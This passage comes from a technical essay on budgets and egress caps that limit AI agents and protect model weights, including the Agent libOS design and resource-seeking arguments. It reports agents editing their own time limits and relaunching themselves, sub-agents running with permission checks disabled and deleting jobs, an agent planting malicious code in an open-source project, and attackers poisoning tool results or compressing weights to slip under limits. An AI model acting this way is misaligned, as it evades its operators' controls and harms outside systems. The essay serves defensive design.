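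If many tasks share a budget, one poisoned task can stop all the others. An attacker may also be able to break the cap itself. Khan warns that carefully chosen inputs could push a call beyond the safety margin of an estimator he calibrated on ordinary prompts.

### Size limits, separate pools and repeated errors

Operators can reduce the loss of service by stopping the waste before it uses up the budget. The simplest way is to limit the size of tool results. With a 16 KiB limit, a 512 KiB result would add about 4,000 tokens to the history instead of 131,000.

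Cutting off a long result can also remove information the agent needs. The maintainers of smolagents, an agent framework in Khan's catalogue, decided against shortening the record of past steps because it "would introduce silent errors". The gateway can avoid this by saving the complete result outside the conversation, telling the agent that it has seen only part of it, and letting the agent search or request the rest. Each request uses some of the budget, but the full text no longer counts against the budget on every later call.

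In the server attack described in *Beyond Max Tokens*, the agent writes most of the wasted text, so a limit on tool results would do little. The operator could instead limit the length of each tool request and the number of calls to any one tool. If a currency converter normally needs one call, a limit of five leaves room for errors and still ends the attack early.

Separate pools limit the damage from a poisoned step, just as fixed shares limit the damage from a sub-agent stuck in a loop. If an agent is booking a flight and a hotel, misleading text from a hotel website can use up only the hotel's pool, so the agent still has tokens for the flight. The recovery pool described in the previous section serves a similar purpose. Separate disk quotas for each user would also stop one person's downloads from shutting out everybody else. Pools help less when the subtasks depend on each other. If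 the agent can't choose a hotel until it knows the flight times, an attack on the flight search stops both bookings.

The gateway of Chen and colleagues guards against false errors by detecting repetition. It compares the arguments and results of recent calls and checks whether the business records have changed. If the agent keeps making the same call, keeps getting the same error, or makes no progress, the gateway suspends ordinary work. These checks follow fixed rules and use no model tokens. During recovery, the agent may not retry a step that has repeatedly failed with the same error unless there is new evidence that it could work.

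Such rules can flag normal work as a loop. An agent that asks every minute whether a long calculation has finished makes identical calls and changes nothing, just like an agent that is stuck. An attacker can also avoid exact repetition. In the attack by Zhou and colleagues, the calls carry a number that goes up each time, so a search for identical calls would probably miss them. Checking whether the calls change any business records wouldn't distinguish them from legitimate lookups, which don't change records either.

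The operator can often let the task continue by disabling a tool instead of stopping the agent. This requires a ledger that records how much consumption each tool caused. Forcepoint recommends such records in SC Media's report, though mainly to show who is spending what. If one search service accounts for 90% of a task's tokens after the first few calls, the gateway can disable that service and let the agent continue with another source, provided one exists and enough budget remains to use it.

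## Which harms do these caps prevent, and do they hold if the agent seeks more?

Most of the overruns described so far cost the operator money or a finished task. Caps on traffic and writes are also meant to limit the damage an agent can do to data, files and other people's systems, but they can do this only for some harms. If legitimate work needs N bytes and a harm needs W bytes, a budget B has to satisfy

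N ≤ B < W.

If the work needs N units of a resource and the harm needs W, a budget can allow the work and prevent the harm only if it is at least N and less than W. No such budget exists when W is less than or equal to N.

### Large assets and the time needed to copy them

Copying out an asset of size W under a daily allowance E takes W/E days. A 500 GB database at 10 GB a day takes 50 days, which gives the operator a good chance of noticing. But 100 agents with separate daily allowances of 10 GB can send 1,000 GB a day in total, enough to copy out the database in half a day. Separate budgets for each task have the same weakness. If an operator starts 50 tasks a day and gives each one a 10 GB budget, the tasks can together copy out the database in a day, even though none of the budgets refills.

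The cap therefore has to cover the total across all agents and tasks. It is simplest to enforce this at the asset, by having the server that holds the database count every byte it sends, whichever agent asked for it. A smaller budget for each task is still useful because it stops a single faulty agent much earlier.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing language model output, gives the principle behind such limits. If only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 GB from it over the network, whatever method they use. The principle is most useful for protecting a model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model, because they are very large files compared with the short texts a model sends to its users. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt proposed limiting the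 total data that leaves the servers running a model. He explained that it might be possible to set this limit so low that an attacker couldn't get the weights out even with complete control of those servers.

A cap is also well suited to protecting model weights because a partial copy is worth much less than a whole one. Half of a model's weights probably won't run, whereas stealing half of a customer database does roughly half the harm of stealing all of it.

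A limit on outgoing data can slow the theft of a model's weights, but it has to be high enough to allow the traffic to customers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, estimate very roughly that OpenAI produces 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is about 1 TB in size. At those figures, the limit by itself would delay a theft by only about a day.

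That estimate assumes the thief uses the whole allowance, which would leave no capacity for customers, and the company would quickly notice. A thief who wants to stay hidden can use only the gap between normal traffic and the limit. Suppose the limit is 1.2 TB a day and customers use 1 TB. The gap is 0.2 TB, so copying a 1 TB model takes five days. If the company compresses its text to a tenth of its size, it can lower the limit to 120 GB a day. The gap shrinks to 20 GB, and the theft takes 50 days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* recommends compression because text generally compresses much better than weights do. It also suggests a stricter arrangement for the most capable models, which would answer questions only within a fixed number of bits. A weaker model would turn those answers into full text for the user.

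An attacker can also compress data. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies this for model weights, so W in the formula has to be the size of the smallest copy still useful to a thief. If the thief can shrink a 500 GB model to a quarter of its size, a limit of 10 GB a day protects it for 12.5 days instead of 50. The paper still recommends strict upload limits, no higher than legitimate users need, and adds limits on transfers between machines inside the data centre. If one set of servers runs the language model and another adds images or sound to the answer, the language-model servers need to send out only text, so their limit can be much lower.

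People can also extract some of a model's value from its ordinary answers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, says that people who query a model over time can work out its approximate weights or details of its design. They may also be able to train a new model on its answers, a process called distillation. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, says that Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it involves roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in the copying model. At 50 KB each, 10,000 transcripts come to 500 MB, or a thousandth of a 500 GB model. No egress cap could block that much text and still let the company serve its customers.

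### Bandwidth limits at Anthropic and in security standards

In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" for the systems that hold its model weights. The controls limit the rate of outgoing traffic, and security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to be so low that even an attacker who had taken over much of its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected. In its fuller report, Anthropic describes the controls as experimental and as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that becomes necessary. It adds that introducing the limits forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems.

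These controls combine a rate limit with detection, so they differ from a cumulative budget. They work if Anthropic can detect and stop a theft in less time than W/E. For a 2 TB model and a limit of 50 GB a day, W/E would be 40 days. Anthropic doesn't publish the limit or its usual detection time, so outsiders can't judge the safety margin.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview, again listed the limits and described them as making theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. Anthropic stated that its protections don't cover state attackers with new methods or insiders who can get access to the systems that process weights. It rated the security of the weights, together with other blocking measures and monitoring after the fact, as only a weak mitigating factor against a model copying its own weights out of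 the company. According to ai.rud.is, the limits were still among ten listed controls in August 2026. Anthropic had removed its caveats on six of the ten from the public version without identifying which six.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out protections against stronger attackers, the most capable state institutions. It calls for hardware that limits outgoing bandwidth, so the limit holds even if nobody detects the attempt. It assumes that the model is much larger than the output it has to send (the condition N < W again) and requires other controls where this isn't true.

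*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, from the research institute RAND, proposes separate facilities for running models, built with strict partitions and data diodes, which pass data in only one direction. These facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

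### Secrets of a few dozen bytes

An encryption key is often 32 bytes long, and a password is usually shorter. In the earlier example, the agent sending a 3 MB report had an outgoing cap of 8 MB, enough for 250,000 such keys. Even a 10 KB cap would leave room for 312. The packet headers in the earlier ping example took up 28 bytes, so a key is hardly larger than the addressing information every message must carry.

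Other valuable information is also small. A description of a new training method might fit on one page. RAND contrasts weights with the algorithmic insights behind a model, which can leak in a conversation or from a visible screen.

A stolen password can also get around the agent's egress cap. The thief can log in from another computer and download the 500 GB database, and the agent's meter records only the message containing the password. A cap at the database server would still apply to the download, which is another reason to put one there.

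Small secrets are safer if the agent never receives them. A gateway can hold the password for a customer database and add it to the agent's requests after they leave the agent's environment. The agent can then use the database but can't reveal the password. If the agent has to see a secret to do its work, protection depends on controlling where the agent can send data.

### Permission and amount in *Agent libOS*

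*Agent libOS* separates permission to send data from the amount an agent may send because each check can catch harms that the other misses. If an unused budget counted as permission, an agent with 5 MB left could send any 5 MB of data to anyone. Without a limit on the amount, approving a recipient for a short report would also allow the agent to send that recipient the whole database.

Before any operation, *Agent libOS* checks that the agent has a right to use the resource, that the operation falls within the current task, and that a policy or a person allows it. The budget is an additional check, and a person's approval doesn't replace a missing right. Data that leaves the system then has to pass a further check of its content and recipient:

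| Request | Recipient may have this data? | Fits in the remaining 8 MB? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 MB report to the customer | Yes | Yes | Sent |
| 30 MB of charts to the customer | Yes | No | Refused |
| 32-byte key to an unknown website | No | Yes | Refused |

To check recipients, the runtime labels data by sensitivity and keeps a recipient register that the agent can't change. When an agent combines data from several sources, the result gets the highest sensitivity label among them. The labels stay attached when one agent passes data to another, so an agent can't remove them by going through a sub-agent. Some recipients may get sensitive data only with a person's consent, which covers one exact message to one recipient and expires at a deadline or once the runtime has sent the message, whichever comes first.

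The labels can block harmless messages. The runtime doesn't remove a label just because the model seems to have ignored the sensitive part of its input. An agent that has read one confidential file may therefore need approval to send a report that contains nothing from it. If this happens often, people may start approving requests without reading them.

In the main evaluation, all 33 test tasks succeeded and passed their safety checks. The paper reports no unauthorised effects out of 119 and no false refusals out of 119. If these had been independent random cases, the true failure rate could still be about 2.5%, and a fixed set of tests is weaker evidence than a random sample. The tests show that the checks can work together without preventing the agent from completing its tasks, at least on those tested.

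### One line in a file and a few requests

Caps on writes and requests have the same limitation as egress caps, because some serious harms need very little of either. Suppose an agent may write 150 MB and make 500 requests:

| Harm | What it takes | Effect of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a disk that has 500 GB free | 500 GB of writes | Prevents it |
| Turning off nightly backups in a configuration file | About 30 bytes of writes | None |
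| Deleting a folder | One command, with almost no data written | None |
| Overloading a website | Many thousands of requests | Prevents most of it |
| Guessing a four-digit code | Up to 10,000 requests | Leaves a 5% chance of success |
| Submitting harmful code to a public project | A few requests | None |

A 150 MB write cap leaves room for five million 30-byte lines, so it won't prevent a harmful one-line change to a configuration file. To prevent that, the operator has to make the file read-only for the agent or have someone review the change. A saved copy of the old file makes the change easier to undo, but doesn't undo what happened in the meantime. For example, if the change turns off backups and a disk then fails, restoring the setting won't bring back the data.

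Deletion can also use little of an agent's budget. ai.rud.is describes an incident from Anthropic's August 2026 report, in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of sensitive computers. Because of old instructions, the agent started sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. A cap on tokens or writes would probably have made little difference, since a command to delete jobs is short. Anthropic has since introduced controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping permission checks.

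Agents have also taken harmful actions against outsiders in few steps. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 distinct actions against real targets on the internet, an average of about two per run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix.

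Those models were running under unusual conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that its model Mythos 5, which took 17 of the 19 actions, was running without its cyber safeguards and that the testers had deliberately given it internet access, so we can't infer from the incident how often such actions occur in ordinary use. A cap on requests would have had to be extremely low to prevent these actions, probably too low for the agent to do its assigned work. A list of permitted addresses would have been more effective, because it would have kept the agent from reaching the project at all.

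When legitimate work requires access to other people's systems, the operator can limit the kinds of request the agent may make. An agent that checks prices needs to read pages but not to create accounts or submit code, so the operator can allow reading without approval and require a person's consent for the other actions. Some websites change data in response to what looks like a request to read a page, so this rule is safest with a short list of sites the operator has tested.

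### Does an agent have reason to seek more resources?

A cap is harder to enforce when the agent gains by exceeding it. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to acquire resources unless their designers prevent it. His example is a chess-playing robot. More computing power helps it play better, and its goal of winning gives it no reason to leave other people's computers alone. Nick Bostrom argued more generally in *Superintelligence* (2014) that agents with very different final goals would have reason to seek resources, because resources are useful for almost any goal.

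The argument needs three premises:

1. The agent chooses its actions by how well they serve a goal.
2. More resources would help it achieve that goal.
3. The gain outweighs whatever the agent loses by getting them.

The first premise holds only in part for agents built from language models. Such an agent can follow a plan over hundreds of steps, but this doesn't show that it has one stable goal behind everything it does. An agent can cause trouble without such a goal, though. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview occasionally ignored users' instructions and common-sense norms to get around technical obstacles, even when this could do damage. Anthropic judged that this behaviour was typically consistent with trying to complete the assigned task, and found no evidence that it came from a hidden goal. An agent that treats its budget as an obstacle to the task could try to get around it for the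 same reason.

Whether more resources help depends on the task. An agent that has finished a simple calculation has almost no use for more tokens. In the results reported earlier, AISI's agents made steady progress on simulated attacks as their token budgets grew, but larger budgets brought little or no improvement on other tasks.

A limited goal doesn't remove an agent's incentive to seek more resources if the agent cares only about the probability of success, because even a tiny increase in that probability is worth pursuing. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make a million paperclips. The agent can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it can always use more resources to check again.

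The third premise is the one that designers can influence most. Suppose an agent's chance of success after using x units of 100,000 tokens is

P(x) = 1 − e^(−x).

The chance of success is 99.3% with 500,000 tokens and 99.995% with a million. An agent that values only success prefers the million, although the second half adds less than one percentage point. Suppose the agent's objective instead subtracts one percentage point for every 100,000 tokens used. It then maximizes P(x) − 0.01x, where x is the number of tokens in hundreds of thousands and P(x) is the chance of success. This is highest at x = ln 100, or about 460,000 tokens, so the agent has no reason to use more even if nobody enforces a cap.

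This solution works only if training gives the agent that trade-off and the penalty covers every resource it could use. If token use is penalized but storage use isn't, the agent may write huge files to save a few tokens. It also matters how much weight the agent gives to permission. An agent could want more tokens and still refuse to take them without approval. It could also seek more harmlessly, by asking a person for a larger budget.

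The argument is a reason to expect agents to seek more than a cap allows in some tasks, especially long, difficult ones where extra resources help. It doesn't show that every capable agent will seek unlimited resources, or how often agents will break rules to get more.

### Drexler's reply about bounded tasks

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler challenged the picture of AI as a single agent with open-ended goals. He argued that people mostly want particular services, such as a translation, a design or a piece of software, and that AI systems can provide these as tasks bounded in time and resources. A system developed to do such a task well doesn't need a goal beyond it, even if it is far better at the task than any human. Without such a goal, it would have no use for more resources once the task was done.

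A cumulative budget fits this approach well because it makes the operator state how much one task may use. But a budget limits what the agent can use without changing what it is trying to do. An agent that has learned to finish no matter how many resources it uses still has that aim under a budget of 5 million tokens. Drexler's reply requires the agent's training to treat the limits as part of the task, so that a solution within the budget counts as better than one that exceeds it.

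The reply also depends on dividing useful work into bounded tasks. This is realistic for a refund or a booking, and companies already divide much larger projects among people with fixed budgets and deadlines. It is harder for an agent that runs a business for years or pursues whatever research seems most promising. An operator can split such work into weekly tasks, but if the agent keeps its notes and plans from one week to the next, those tasks may amount to one long task with a budget that refills. The operator would then also need an overall cap and someone to review the plans between tasks.

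Drexler shows that people can get a great deal of useful work from bounded systems, but developers may still build open-ended agents when those are more convenient. A customer may prefer an agent that keeps working without asking for approval, and a developer who insists on narrow limits may lose that customer.

Omohundro and Bostrom's argument is largely compatible with Drexler's reply, because they describe what follows if an agent pursues a goal without regard to limits, and Drexler describes a way to avoid building such an agent. An operator who can't tell which kind of agent they have should choose controls that don't depend on its motives.

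### The AI Scientist's time limit and checkpoints

An early case shows that an agent can exceed its limits without a lasting desire for resources. Sakana AI and its academic partners presented a system that used language models to propose machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and write papers about the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that when some experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it changed the code to save a checkpoint of the model after every training step, using nearly a terabyte of storage. In a third, it wrote code that started the system again, and the number of running processes grew until someone stepped in.

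A later account, *AI Finds A Way* (2026), shows the edited code and reports an increase from two hours to four. It calls the environment a controlled sandbox, an isolated area for running code. But the 2024 paper says the system had "minimal direct sandboxing", which fits the events better.

The paper supports a simpler explanation for these events than power-seeking, which some accounts attribute to the AI. The system's job included editing code, and the time limit was in code it could edit. Extending the limit was one way to let the experiment finish, as a human programmer might do with a slow test. The checkpoints look like waste, since they gave the system no obvious advantage. If one checkpoint takes 100 MB, saving one after each of 10,000 steps fills a terabyte.

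The case is therefore weak evidence for the resource-acquisition argument, but good evidence that limits should be set where the system can't change them. The same time limit, enforced by a separate program that the system couldn't access, would have stopped the slow experiments whatever code the system wrote. A storage quota would have stopped the checkpoints. The paper recommends isolated containers, restricted internet access and limits on storage.

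### All consumption has to pass the meter

A cap holds only if all consumption passes through a meter that the agent can't alter or bypass. The AI Scientist could alter its time limit. The operator can prevent this by putting the meter, the ledger and the limit outside the agent's control, for example on the gateway or host machine described earlier.

Ensuring that an agent can't avoid the meter is harder, because the operator has to know every route to the resource. The budgets in *Agent libOS*, for instance, cover only what passes through its runtime. In the incident with the deleted jobs, Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the sub-agents, so a budget that relied on the same logs would not have counted either.

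An agent can also use resources that belong to someone else. If it sends questions to an outside chatbot, the tokens the chatbot uses don't appear on the operator's meter. If each question takes 4 KB, an agent allowed 8 MB of outgoing traffic can send 2,000 questions. A chatbot that used 10,000 tokens on each would use 20 million tokens in total, for an agent whose own budget might be 5 million. A token cap therefore depends on network controls as well as on the token count.

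An operator can test whether the meter is complete by comparing independent measurements. If the gateway records 40 MB of outgoing traffic for a task and the host's firewall records 65 MB, packet headers can't account for the whole difference, and the agent may have a route that bypasses the gateway. This works for bytes but won't reveal tokens that an outside service used, because no local meter counts them.

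The other way is to test the barriers themselves. Anthropic runs automatic tests to check, for example, that two machines that aren't supposed to exchange network traffic can't. An operator could have a test program try to reach another model provider, write to the ledger or start a process outside the task's control group. Each attempt should fail, and the operator should repeat the tests after every change to the system. These tests cover only the routes that somebody has thought of. Anthropic acknowledges that mistakes in setting up its sandboxes may sometimes allow an attacker as skilled as Mythos Preview to escape.

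A cap is easiest to enforce when all use of the resource passes through one point. If all data from a server leaves through one cable and separate hardware limits what that cable carries, the limit on network traffic holds even if an attacker controls the server. Tokens have no such single point, because many companies offer models over the internet. The operator has to block every route to models except the gateway that enforces the cap, including routes through websites that use a model without advertising it.
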